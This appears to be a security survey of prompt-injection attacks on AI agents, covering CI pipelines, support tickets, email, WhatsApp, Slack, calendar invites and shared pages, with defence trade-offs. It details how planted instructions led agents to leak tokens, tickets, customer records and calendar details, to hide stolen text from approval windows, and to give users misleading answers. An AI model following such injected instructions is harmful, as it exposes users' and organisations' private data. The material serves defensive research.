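When the researchers put a request for GITHUB_TOKEN in the text of an issue, none of the seven models they tried revealed it. Some cruder approaches were blocked by the runner rather than the model. The sandbox hid the token from the agent's shell commands, and network rules stopped the agent from sending data to an outside server. The agent could still leak data through its review comment, because posting that comment is its job.

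The researchers also tested an attack that Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested when they asked it for ideas. The attacker plants instructions in the error message of a failing test. A second workflow passes the message to an agent that repairs failures, and the agent then moves the label of a published release onto unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the owner's account. It failed from an outsider's fork because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for, so the repair job never started.

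The only successful attempt to list private repositories was against Cline. Its workflow started whenever anybody mentioned @cline in a comment, and the agent could use its tools without restriction. The researchers wrote an issue that presented the request for the list as a routine diagnostic check. In all five runs, the agent listed the owner's private repositories in its reply, where anyone able to read the issue could see them.

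The list reveals names but not code, though a name can reveal an unannounced product or a client. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model that was also vulnerable to attacks that GPT-5 refused. The same request failed against Claude and Gemini. The model wasn't the only weakness, because the agent presumably also had a credential with broader access than GITHUB_TOKEN, as the agent in GitLost did. The researchers recommend letting only project members call the agent.

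### What simulators miss

Most tests of prompt injection replace real services with a simulator, which gives the model imitation tools and uses the model's requests to assess whether the attack would have worked. Isbarov and colleagues moved ten injection tasks into three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the simulated results with live results for 69 channels. Each channel is a combination of an attack, a model and the agent's job.

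Fourteen of the 69 had succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo missed ten of these (71.4%) and wrongly predicted success for eight of the 55 that had failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all fourteen.

The simulators missed attacks even when a model did what the attacker wanted. The model would request the saved token from the imitation runner and get an empty result because the simulator had never saved one, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. The simulators also raised false alarms because they lacked the sandbox and network rules that stop some attacks on a real runner.

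InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results 79.7% of the time, more than AgentDojo's 73.9%, because they predicted that attacks would fail on every channel. When most attacks fail, a test can have a high agreement score without detecting any of the attacks that succeed.

The 71.4% is not a general error rate for AgentDojo. The researchers chose six of the ten tasks because they depend on things found only on a real runner, two because a real runner blocks them, and only two as ordinary controls. The channels also reuse the same ten tasks and five models, so the researchers' error range of 45% to 88% is probably too narrow. The researchers acknowledge that these simulators were not designed for build pipelines.

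A simulated score can still show how readily a model follows injected instructions. To learn whether a pipeline's credentials are safe, a team also needs to know where the runner keeps them and how data can leave it. A simulator without those details can overstate or understate the risk.

### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary review tasks.

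| Change to the workflow | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save GITHUB_TOKEN at checkout | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Delete Markdown files before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
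| Token, tool and Markdown changes together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Those three, and only trusted authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Changing the checkout takes one line and had no drawbacks in the test. The researchers recommend the change to every project that uses the checkout step, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect API keys, because the agent's own software needs them and holds them in memory.

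Restricting the agent's tools stopped every credential theft in the test. The five attacks that still worked either misled the review or increased its cost. The restriction also prevented the agent from completing the one ordinary task that needed shell commands. A partial restriction may not be enough, however. Google's workflow already limited its agent to five simple commands for reading and printing text, and the researchers still got credentials out of it. Fendley and colleagues likewise found that lists of permitted commands often leave another way to do what a blocked command does. Guan advises giving an agent no tools or secrets by default and adding only those its job requires.

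Deleting Markdown files, the format of CLAUDE.md and its equivalents, removes the planted instructions but also keeps the agent from reviewing real changes to the documentation. It doesn't cover every file that an agent may obey, either. Gemini's software loads custom commands from another type of file, which the researchers didn't test, and providers keep adding such features.

Running the agent only for trusted authors blocked every attack in the test because they all came from outsiders. In an open project, this restriction removes automatic review for the contributors whose work the maintainers know least about.

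Maintainers can instead approve each outside contributor's run by hand. Refusing a run blocks the attack, but an approved run has all the same weaknesses, so they have to spot any planted instructions before approving it. Fendley and colleagues describe two ways to evade this check. An attacker can hide the instructions in text that GitHub doesn't display, or submit something harmless and edit it after the maintainer has reviewed it but before the agent reads it.

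## Support tickets that carry the attack in and the data out

An organisation uses a service desk to take in requests for help, so that people with little access to its systems can ask people with much more. Each request becomes a ticket, a record with a description, a status and a thread of messages. Whoever opened the ticket can follow it and read the replies.

An outsider writes the ticket, an agent reads it with the access of the support staff, and the reply goes back to the outsider, so an attacker needs no separate destination for the stolen data. In GitLost the stolen text also came back under the attacker's own issue, but on a public page where anyone might have noticed it. Normally only the company and the customer can read a support thread. A filter that looks for public pages or unfamiliar addresses would miss the leak, because the thread is private and replies to the customer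 are expected.

Submitting a ticket is rarely hard. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), a report from the network security firm Cato Networks, describes a single Google search that turned up many companies' support portals. Some support desks accept anonymous tickets. Atlassian (2026), which makes the service desk Jira Service Management, announced in June that administrators of a sister product could open its help centre to public sign-up and anonymous visitors without loosening access to their other projects.

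### One theft, step by step

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run their IT help desks. Its AI features, including agents, are called Now Assist. In 2025 Aaron Costello got Now Assist to copy a ticket for a user who wasn't allowed to read it. At the time, he led security research at AppOmni, which sells monitoring for such software.

Costello set up both the attacker and the victim. The attacker's account could open tickets but not read other people's, and ServiceNow's access rules kept it out of ticket INC0000001. The victim was an administrator with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and summarises incident tickets so that staff can sort them. The other can read, create and update records across a large family of tables.

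Using the attacker's account, Costello opened ticket INC0000002 and put instructions in its description field. The instructions told any agent reading the ticket to first copy the description of INC0000001 into INC0000002, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so alone.

| Step | Account | Permission used |
|---|---|---|
| Open INC0000002 with the instructions in it | Attacker | Create a ticket |
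| Set an agent to work on INC0000002 | Administrator | Use the agents |
| Read INC0000002, then INC0000001 | Administrator, through an agent | Read other people's tickets |
| Write the stolen text into INC0000002 | Administrator, through the record-managing agent | Update a ticket |
| Open INC0000002 and read the result | Attacker | Read one's own ticket |

Neither the attacker's account nor the administrator's exceeded its permissions. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, so ServiceNow checked whether the administrator, not the attacker, had the right to read INC0000001.

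The handover between agents relies on agent discovery. When an agent can't finish a task, a background component looks for another that can, among agents that are on the same team and marked as discoverable. ServiceNow's default models support discovery, and by default ServiceNow puts agents published to the same chat channel on one team and marks them as discoverable. A company could therefore publish a harmless summariser and a powerful record editor to the same channel and connect the two without knowing it. Someone reviewing only the summariser's tools would see that it reads tickets, but not that it can hand tasks to the record editor.

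ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the test. Costello doesn't report the number of attempts, so the test shows that the protection can miss such an attack but not how often it does. The victim was an administrator, but stealing one ticket probably didn't require administrator rights, because ordinary support workers routinely read other people's tickets. Those rights matter more in Costello's other tests, in which an agent gave the attacker's account the administrator role or emailed records out of the system.

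The attacker used an account that already existed in the organisation's ServiceNow. On an IT help desk, that probably means an employee or someone using an employee's stolen login.

### A customer's message and a developer's database

Supabase provides databases that developers, many of them working alone, use to build apps. In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis published a demonstration of an attack that requires only the access a customer has (quoted and discussed in Willison, 2025).

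In the example, a support app keeps its tickets and messages in two database tables. Tansive explains that a third table holds API keys that nobody outside the company should see. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets, which it does through Supabase's MCP server. One customer, the attacker, has posted a message telling the agent to read the table of keys and add its contents to the thread. According to Pomerium, which sells access controls, the agent needs only two database commands, one to read the keys and one to insert them as a new message. When the attacker reloads the ticket, the keys appear in what looks like a reply from support.

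Supabase's row-level security lets developers decide which rows of a table each user may see, so the attacker could not have read the keys directly. But the agent connected through the service role, a privileged account to which those rules don't apply. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase disputes that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, saying that the rules stay fully enforced and that the server may simply operate at a higher privilege. That is accurate, but the developer's keys are in the customer's ticket either way.

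The attack is somewhat easier in the demonstration because the attacker knows the name of the table to ask for. A real attacker might have to let the agent search for valuable data. The attack also needs a developer who reads customers' messages through an agent with full access to the live database, and nobody has published a count of how many developers do this.

Cato demonstrated the attack in June 2025, a month after Atlassian released an MCP server for its products. A support engineer used Claude, connected to that server, to handle an external ticket. Instructions in the ticket made Claude fetch internal data from Jira Service Management and write it into the same ticket. The attacker never connected to the MCP server, because Claude did all the reading and writing through the engineer's account. Waizel and colleagues, like Costello, don't report how many attempts they made.

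Sometimes the ticket carries the attack in, but the data leaves by another route. Willison (2025) described a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which a support email automatically became a Jira ticket, which a developer's Cursor agent read. The planted text instructed the agent to find a credential in the company's code, which it called by a harmless-sounding invented name, and send it to a web address where the attacker could collect it. Because the credential did not leave through the ticket, blocking replies to the customer would not have prevented the theft.

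### What the vendors replied

All of these cases are demonstrations with no known victims. Supabase said in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer losing data through MCP. Cato Networks (2026) still described the Atlassian attack as a proof of concept in its March threat report, and Costello writes only about his own tests.

A victim might not notice such a theft. In the ServiceNow test, the stolen text overwrote the ticket description that had held the attacker's instructions. Anyone who opened the ticket afterwards would see one customer's text in another's ticket and might take it for a clerical mistake. The instructions would remain only in the record's history, if the organisation kept one.

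ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and changed its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior" under certain default settings, not a bug in the AI. He advised putting agents with different duties on separate teams and running powerful tools in supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action before it happens. He says the attacks succeed only when the tools run without supervision.

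Atlassian published a note telling customers that connecting MCP clients to its products is their own choice. In it, the company warns that AI models are highly susceptible to instructions hidden in what they read, and recommends minimal access, human approval before any change, and logging. The note doesn't mention Cato, so it may not be a response to the demonstration.

Supabase was the most candid, admitting that its defenses reduced the risk without eliminating it. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, tested this approach on weaker models, and experimented with software to detect dangerous text. Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers. Willison acknowledged that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have prevented the agent from inserting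 the keys into the thread, but he wanted the documentation to explain the danger much more explicitly.

The advice about production data suits a developer testing an app, who could use made-up tickets just as well. It doesn't help a support team, whose tickets are all real. Supabase also concedes that many people building apps with AI have no separate test database, so the developers who most need the advice will find it hard to follow.

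Cato recommends blocking or flagging any MCP call that creates, adds or edits something, a rule its own product can enforce. This would suit an engineer who only wants summaries. On a support desk where the agent answers customers, blocking those calls would stop the agent from working, and flagging them would raise an alert for every ordinary reply.

### Internal notes and replies to the customer

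A ticket's thread usually mixes replies, which the customer can read and often also gets by email, with internal notes, which only staff can read. Staff use the notes to discuss a problem, hand it over or record something the customer shouldn't know. In Atlassian's service desk software, a single true-or-false setting called "public" decides which kind a message is, according to *Claude for Jira Service Management* (Kira, 2026), a post on the blog of eesel, which sells its own support agent.

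Atlassian's MCP server gave agents one tool for commenting. According to *Claude MCP enhancement*, a request on Atlassian's developer forum, the tool used the general Jira interface, which has no "public" setting, so every comment reached the customer as a reply. *MCP tool addCommentToJiraIssue cannot create or update public comments* explains that the tool's visibility setting accepts only a group or role of Jira users. Choosing one did not turn the comment into an internal note.

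Dejan (2026), in *MCP Server for JSM*, ran into this problem while building an agent to sort tickets and write first responses. The team wanted it to leave notes for colleagues, such as that a ticket looked like a known bug, but each of its comments went to the customer with an email notification. When Duong (2026), in *Atlassian MCP connector with Claude*, asked about the same problem in June, a forum volunteer suggested that Claude draft the note and a person post it.

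So an agent can leak internal information through this tool without any attacker. An attack also becomes easier, because the attacker doesn't have to plant an instruction to send anything to the customer. They can plant one to record findings for the support team, which looks more innocent both to the model and to an engineer who has to approve the call and may believe they are approving a note.

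Atlassian has since rebuilt the server, and in October 2026 it added twelve tools for handling service requests. Kira found that none of them posts a reply or an internal note, so an agent still has to use the general Jira tool to comment. Atlassian's *Supported tools* describes that tool only as adding or editing a comment, and Kira concludes that readers can't tell from the documentation whether the requester will see the text. A cautious team would assume that the requester can see it until the team has tested the tool with a customer account.

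Other connectors let the agent choose whether a comment is public or internal. Glama's *add_request_comment* describes an independently written Jira connector whose comment tool has the "public" setting. Another help desk connector in Glama's directory also uses one tool for both, and shows a comment to the customer unless the agent marks it as internal. This is better than having no setting, because an agent working as intended can write an internal note. But the model fills in the setting, so a hijacked agent can change it.

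A company that lets an agent use such a tool lets it write to both audiences. To allow notes but hold replies for approval, the company needs a rule that checks the setting in every call. Separate tools for notes and replies would make this much simpler, if the company could grant them separately. Atlassian has administrators grant access to groups of actions, and the group that includes commenting also includes creating and editing tickets.

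Internal notes can leak too. Atlassian's *A Customer Notification was sent from an internal comment* documents a bug that notifies a customer mentioned by name in an internal comment, if the customer is both a watcher of the ticket and a participant in it. A hijacked agent could write such a mention, though the attacker would need to be both a watcher and a participant. Atlassian's *External Customers are able to add Internal Comments to tickets* describes how, under some permission settings, a customer's email can be added to the ticket as an internal comment. An agent that trusts internal notes because it assumes staff wrote them could then take instructions from an outsider.

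In Costello's attack, the agent changed the ticket's description, which the ticket's author could read, so the attack did not need a comment of either kind. To know what an agent can reveal, a service desk has to check every field that the agent can edit and the requester can see.

### Limiting the agent to the requester's records

The most direct defence is to let an agent handling a ticket read only what the ticket's author is allowed to read. One commenter on GitLost proposed a similar limit for agents that answer public issues.

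This would probably have stopped all three thefts in which the data came back through a ticket. ServiceNow already barred the attacker's account from INC0000001. Row-level security would have stopped a Supabase customer's own login from reading the keys. An outside customer of Jira Service Management could not have opened the internal data that Claude fetched for Cato. In each case the organisation already had a rule against the attacker reading the data, but the rule did not stop the agent because it ran under someone else's account.

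It is difficult to give the agent the right account. Atlassian's MCP server is limited to the permissions of whoever is signed in, as Kira notes, and Now Assist by default uses those of whoever starts the agent. On a service desk, that person is usually a member of staff. To give the agent the customer's permissions instead, a team has to start a separate run for each ticket, with a credential that covers only that customer.

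Limiting the agent to certain tables is easier. In the Supabase case, a database account that could access only the tickets and their messages would have protected the API keys, but not other customers' messages, which are in the same tables.

Some support tickets can't be handled using only one customer's records. Suppose a customer of a payroll company reports that this month's payslips show the wrong tax. To answer well, the agent needs to know whether other customers have reported the same fault, whether the engineers have found the cause, and whether there is a temporary fix. None of that information belongs to the customer, and some of it names other customers. The company could keep a cleaned-up list of known faults for the agent to read, but somebody has to write it, and a new fault won't be on the list during the first few hours, when many of the tickets about it arrive.

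A task that covers a whole ticket queue has no single requester. An agent that looks for duplicates, ranks tickets by urgency or lists the latest ones for a developer has to read many customers' messages together, and any of them could contain instructions. The developer in the Supabase demonstration asked for this kind of list. Such an agent could work without permission to write in any ticket and give its results to the staff member who asked.

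The defence also depends on identifying the requester correctly. A visitor who hasn't signed in has no records, so the agent can offer that person only public information. A requester who appears to be known may be an impostor. Waizel and colleagues describe, but did not test, a scenario in which an attacker takes over the email account of a company's business partner and submits a request with the partner's access. An agent limited to the requester's records would give this attacker only the partner's data, whereas an agent with staff access could expose every customer's data.

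A desk that needs internal information to answer its tickets could use two agents. One would see only the requester's records and write to the requester. The other would search the internal material and write notes for staff, who would decide what to pass on. The two would have to be on separate teams, because otherwise one could recruit the other, as in Costello's test. The second agent would also need a tool that can write only internal notes. Atlassian's MCP server has no such tool, so a desk using it would have to build one on the service desk interface or have the agent give its findings to staff outside the ticket.

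## Email, chat messages and calendar invites

An email tool lets the agent choose who receives a message, whereas the service desk determines who can read a reply to a support ticket. A hijacked agent can therefore email stolen data to any address, including the attacker's. Chat connectors similarly let the agent choose a phone number or channel, and calendar connectors let it choose the guests.

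Delivery makes these thefts fast and hard to undo, though software can check the recipient named in the tool call before the message leaves.

### How an attacker gets onto an email

A typical email tool accepts main recipients, copy and blind-copy recipients, a subject, a body and sometimes attachments. In the simplest theft, the agent enters the attacker's address as a main recipient. A blind copy is harder to notice. Suppose a purchasing manager at a furniture maker asks her agent to email the timber budget to the firm's accountant, and the hijacked agent blind-copies the attacker, a sawmill. The accountant gets the expected message and can't see that the sawmill got it too, because mail programs hide blind-copy recipients from the others.

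The agent can also leak data by replying to an email that the attacker sent. For example, a sawmill bidding for a firm's order asks about a delivery date, and the agent includes the rival bids in its reply. The sawmill is a real supplier that the firm writes to every week, so its address would not make the manager suspicious or trigger a filter.

Some connectors let an agent save email drafts but not send them. Outsiders can't read a draft, and a person has to open it before it goes out, so the protection depends on how carefully that person checks it. Replies usually include the earlier messages below the new text, and a hijacked agent could put stolen data there. The user might read only the new lines at the top and press send. If the connector also has a tool for sending existing drafts, the agent can send the draft without the user.

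According to a SoylentNews report on a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot and most similar chat assistants can't send email or submit web forms on their own, so attackers have turned to images and links that carry data out when fetched. Companies that build their own agents, however, often let them send email because handling mail is the agent's job.

### A customer-service agent that replied to anyone

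Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building agents without code. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes the builder's work as writing instructions in plain English and pressing a few buttons. One example Microsoft showcased on its YouTube channel was a customer-service agent built by the consulting firm McKinsey. Any email that reached the agent's inbox triggered it to look up the customer's details and forward the request to the right representative.

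Sharbat's employer, the security firm Zenity, built a simplified replica and connected it to Salesforce, which many companies use to keep their customer records. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the researchers then attacked it by email. They first got the agent to reply with the names of its files and tools. They then wrote again to ask for "Customer Support Account Owners.csv" and received the complete file a few seconds later. Finally, they told the agent to read Salesforce records with its tool and send them the results. It sent dozens of customer records, as many as fitted into one email.

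The replica's file had about ten rows, though Zenity and much of the press describe the attack as the theft of an entire customer database. Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. An attacker could keep sending emails, so this limit would probably slow the theft of a large database without preventing it. Nobody was using the agent when the emails arrived, so nobody could refuse the reply.

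*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses distrust of security researchers' reports and calls many of them overhyped, but describes this one as sobering. It is unclear how many real agents resemble the replica. SecurityWeek reported that more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents were reachable from the internet, but a reachable agent doesn't necessarily have access to customer records or permission to email strangers.

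Zenity reported the flaw in February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix in April and paid a bounty of $8,000. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggest that it mainly added a classifier, software that tries to recognise injected instructions and keep them from reaching the agent. Zenity's original emails no longer work, but the firm argues that reworded ones would, since an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. That is likely, because Noma got past GitHub's guardrail by rewording a request, though Zenity didn't publish a new wording that got past the classifier.

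Zenity's main advice is to define exactly which addresses may trigger an agent. This suits an agent that processes reports from three known contractors, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from strangers. Even if the company accepted mail only from existing customers, a dishonest customer or someone using a stolen mailbox could still attack the agent.

Limiting the agent's emails to company staff would have been simpler than using a classifier, which has to recognise every hostile email. Zenity describes the agent's task as forwarding requests to the company's own representatives. If the email tool had been able to send only to them, the injected instructions could still have hijacked the agent, but the customer records would have gone to a colleague.

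### Forms in, email out

An attacker can get an agent to email them without emailing the agent first. In April 2026 the security firm Capsule published two attacks that started with a web form, one against Copilot Studio and the other against Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes both.

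In the Copilot Studio attack, which Capsule named ShareLeak, the attacker typed instructions into an ordinary form field, such as the comments box, in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files and lists within a company. The agent that processed the form received the comment combined with its own instructions and followed the attacker's instructions. It read customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists and emailed them out. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious but did not stop the agent from sending the data.

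In Capsule's other attack, PipeLeak, the attacker put instructions in a lead form, which companies use on their websites to collect potential customers' details. When an employee later asked the agent to review the new lead, the agent followed the instructions, fetched other leads and emailed them out. Capsule showed that the agent could do this with many records at once.

| | ShareLeak (Copilot Studio) | PipeLeak (Agentforce) |
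|---|---|---|
| What starts the agent | Someone submits the form | An employee asks about the lead |
| What the agent reads | SharePoint lists of customers | Other leads in Salesforce |
| Vendor's response | Patch and a CVE number | Fix for the specific scenario; email confirmation on by default |

Microsoft repaired its platform centrally, so customers had nothing to install. Its public record of the flaw, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared on 22 January, about twelve weeks before Capsule gave the details. CSO Online gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high, while Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) calls the flaw critical. Capsule sells software that checks an agent's actions as they happen, and it released its findings on the day it announced its funding. It therefore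 had a reason to make the flaws sound severe, though its account of what the agents did may well be accurate.

Claw Times, a news aggregator, reported that Microsoft's patch had not fully prevented the leak. CSO Online's account doesn't support this. It says that data got out even though the safety mechanisms had raised a flag, but that seems to describe Capsule's original test, before the patch.

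Salesforce at first called the email route "configuration-specific", because customers could already require a person to confirm the agent's actions. Capsule replied that manual approval undermines the purpose of an autonomous agent. This objection is stronger for ShareLeak, where submitting a form started the agent, possibly at night. In PipeLeak, an employee had just asked for the review and could have been shown the recipient's address. According to Claw Times, Salesforce later turned on confirmation by default for emails that agents send.

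A recipient check would be less effective against PipeLeak than against Zenity's replica. Lead forms usually ask for an email address, and a sales agent may have good reason to write to it, so an attacker who enters their own address becomes an expected recipient.

Blocking email still leaves an agent able to leak data through its network requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports on SalesBleed, an attack that Zenity published in September 2026. It too began with a lead form, but the agent leaked company names and deal sizes through DNS, the system computers use to look up website addresses. The agent sent no message, so a rule about recipients could not stop the leak. Salesforce had fixed the flaw in August. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes an earlier attack by Noma that also came in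 through a lead form and used an expired web domain to collect the data.

### WhatsApp and shared chat channels

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) demonstrates a theft through WhatsApp. In the attack, the user has connected an agent to a trustworthy WhatsApp connector and to an MCP server that the attacker runs. The server looks harmless when the user approves it, but it later changes the description of its tool. The new description contains instructions for the agent to redirect its outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's message history in them.

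The WhatsApp attack is a form of tool poisoning in which the trusted connector sends the data, and the hostile server that supplies the poisoned tool never receives any of it. Willison explains a simpler version, in which a tool for adding two numbers has an extra text input. The tool's description contains an instruction for the model to put the contents of a private file there, and the tool then passes them to an outside server. A user could stop that leak by blocking the hostile server's connections, because the data passes through that server.

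WhatsApp's encryption doesn't prevent this attack because it only protects a message between the sender's device and the recipient's. Here, the user's own account sends the message to the attacker.

The user could still notice the theft when the agent asks permission to send the message. Invariant Labs made this harder by having the agent put a long run of spaces before the stolen text, which pushed the text out of view in the approval window. A careful user could also check the phone number, but people rarely know their contacts' numbers, so they would have trouble spotting a wrong one if the connector shows only digits.

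Some messaging tools can send files from the computer as well as messages. OSV's *WhatsApp MCP*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a WhatsApp connector whose sending function accepted the location of any file on the computer as an attachment. Before version 0.2.1, any other program running under the same user account could call the function without a password and send out private keys or source code. Companies may not realise that a connector for sending messages can also read files.

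In a workplace service such as Slack, the agent names a channel as the recipient instead of a person, and two companies can share a channel. The furniture maker might share one called "timber-orders" with a sawmill. A request to post there looks internal, and the tool call and channel name may not show that the sawmill's staff are members. To check who would receive the message, software would have to look up the channel's members, and repeat the check over time because new people can join.

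A hijacked agent can leak data through a private Slack channel even if only the user's colleagues can read its posts. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* examined a Slack connector that Anthropic had published and no longer maintains. When someone posts a link, Slack visits the linked page to build a preview. A hijacked agent could therefore post a link to the attacker's server with private data in the address, and Slack would send the data there when it visited the link. A company that relies on limiting the agent's channels also has to turn off previews for the agent's posts.

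### An invitation as the way in and the way out

A calendar event has a title, a time, a free-text description and a list of guests. Anyone who knows a person's email address can send them an invitation, and the event may appear on their calendar before they respond. An agent that checks the calendar will then read the description too.

By August 2025, researchers had used calendar invitations and emails to hijack Google's Gemini assistant. According to OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), instructions in these messages gave them access to a user's emails and location and control of smart home devices. In January 2026, the security firm Miggo showed that attackers could also use the calendar to get stolen data out.

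Miggo sent a user a calendar invitation with instructions in the description. Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini read all the user's events, including Miggo's. It then summarised the user's meetings for a particular day and put the summary in the description of a new event. According to Android Authority, Gemini told the user only that the time was free.

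SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* says the attack needed no user interaction. The user didn't have to open or accept the invitation, but they did have to ask Gemini about their schedule. That requirement makes little difference for someone who uses the assistant every day.

Accounts differ on how the attacker could read the new event. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* says that Gemini added the attacker to it, but also quotes a statement from Miggo itself that the event was visible to the attacker in many enterprise calendar configurations. SiliconANGLE (2026) agrees with Miggo's explanation, but says "some" configurations.

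The difference affects who could carry out the attack. If Gemini added a guest, any stranger with an email address could collect the summary. If the attacker relied on the calendar's sharing settings, they probably needed an account in the same company, where colleagues can often see each other's events. Such a colleague could already see the target's ordinary meetings, but not the details of those marked private. The attack would then work by copying those details into an event with ordinary visibility. SiliconANGLE's version seems more reliable because it fits Miggo's wording. If it is right, the demonstrated attack is mainly a danger from insiders and stolen accounts.

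An attacker who is a stranger to the victim could plausibly still steal data through any assistant that can add guests. The assistant would write the data into an invitation and add the attacker as a guest, and calendar services normally email each guest a copy. A reply to the attacker's original invitation could also carry data, since people can add a note when they accept or decline, and the note goes back to the organiser.

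Miggo's instructions evaded Google's defences against malicious prompts. Each step, such as summarising a day or creating an event, is something users often request from a calendar assistant. Checking the event itself would have given stronger evidence of an attack. The user had asked a question that Gemini could answer without writing anything, so a new event was unexpected whatever its description contained.

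### Reach, visibility and recall

| Channel | Who can receive the data | What the user might notice | Taking it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone with an address | A message in the sent folder | Rarely possible after the first seconds |
| WhatsApp | Anyone with a number on the service | A chat with an unknown number | The sender can delete it for a limited time |
| Shared channel | Members of the channel | A post in a place colleagues read | The sender can often delete it |
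| Calendar event | Guests, or people who can see the calendar | An extra event | Deleting it doesn't erase emailed copies |

Email has the widest reach of these channels and is the hardest to take back. Gmail's undo feature only delays delivery, for up to 30 seconds, and Outlook's recall works mainly within one organisation. An attacker with a mailbox at another provider keeps whatever arrives. An agent that replies to customers overnight will have sent the data long before anyone checks the sent folder, if anyone does.

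Deleting a chat message may hide it from a recipient who hasn't opened it, but an attacker who expects the message can copy it immediately or save it automatically. The same is true in a shared channel, though a colleague who reads the channel might ask why the agent has posted a list of prices. Deleting the post soon afterwards might help if the sawmill's staff are asleep.

The new event in Miggo's attack was visible on the target's own calendar. The attacker relied on the user not opening it, which was more likely to work in a busy week than on a day with few other events. Since Gemini had already answered the question, the user had no particular reason to check.

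### When a fixed recipient list works

A fixed list of recipients works when the people who need the agent's messages are few and known in advance. An agent that sends meeting notes to a project team can have the team's addresses written into its settings. The agent that Zenity copied needed to reach the company's representatives, so their addresses could have been written into its settings too. Judging by its name, the file that the researchers stole was a list of those representatives.

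The builder can go further and remove the recipient from the model's control. A tool such as "notify the account owner" would accept only a customer's name and a message, and ordinary code would look up the owner's address. A hijacked agent could still write any message, but only to that owner. This is safer than a general email tool with a warning in the agent's instructions, because the code doesn't read the attacker's text and so can't be manipulated by it.

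A sales agent that follows up on new leads has no such list, because its job is to write to people the company doesn't know. The builder's best option is a reply-only tool, which sends the answer to the address the request came from. This helps if the instructions come from someone other than the requester, for instance in a document that an honest customer has forwarded, but not if the requester is the attacker, as in Zenity's test. The company then has to limit what the agent can read, as a service desk can do by restricting it to the requester's own records.

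A fixed list of recipients only partly suits a personal assistant, because people write to the same colleagues most days but also need to email a new landlord or a job applicant. If the user says "send this to Dana", software can set the recipient from the request before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote. This doesn't work when the address is in the material the agent has to read. If a user asks the agent to reply to everyone who applied for a job, the agent has to take addresses from strangers' emails, and one of those strangers could add an extra address and a reason to use it. The remaining options are to ask the user about each new address or accept the risk.

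Anyone who keeps a list of approved recipients also has to check what each entry covers. Allowing a company's domain lets the agent write to all of its staff, which may be acceptable, but allowing gmail.com lets it write to anyone with a free Gmail account. A single approved address may be a mailing list with outside members. The list has to be applied to the copy fields too, and it's useless if the agent also has a tool that can set up automatic forwarding in the mailbox. Allowing only the user's own address isn't quite safe either, as the images in Copilot Cowork's emails to its user showed.

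The agent may also be able to change the list of approved recipients. Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, a summary of attacks on several companies' products, describes one on Salesforce's Einstein assistant in which a planted support case rerouted customer communications through the attacker's email addresses. Presumably the agent replaced the addresses in the customer records. The company's later emails would then go to the attacker, even if an employee wrote them and the software checked every recipient against those records. The list therefore needs to be stored where the agent cannot change it.

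## Shared documents, wikis and public comments

A list of approved recipients doesn't help when an agent writes to a shared page, because a page edit has no recipient. The agent names a page and supplies text, and the service shows that text to everyone who can open the page. Someone may have set the page's permissions months earlier, for reasons unrelated to the agent's task.

Three widely used products show how this works. Notion is an online workspace of pages and databases. Confluence is Atlassian's wiki, where colleagues write and edit shared pages grouped into spaces. Google Docs is a word processor that stores its files in Google Drive.

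### How outsiders get access to a page

Someone can give outsiders access to a page by inviting them by name, turning on a link that works for anybody, opening the page to the whole web, or putting it inside a page or folder that outsiders can already read. The table compares these routes, based on Notion's *Sharing & permissions settings*, Atlassian's *How secure are public links?* and other help pages from Notion, Atlassian and Google.

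| Route | Notion | Confluence | Google Docs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation by name | Guest on chosen pages | Guest in one space | Person invited to a file or folder |
| Link for anyone | View, comment or edit | View only, except for whiteboards | View, comment or edit |
| Open to the web | A page published as a Notion Site | A space with anonymous access | A file published to the web |
| New page in a shared area | Takes the parent page's access | Open to the space's guests unless someone restricts it | Takes the folder's access |

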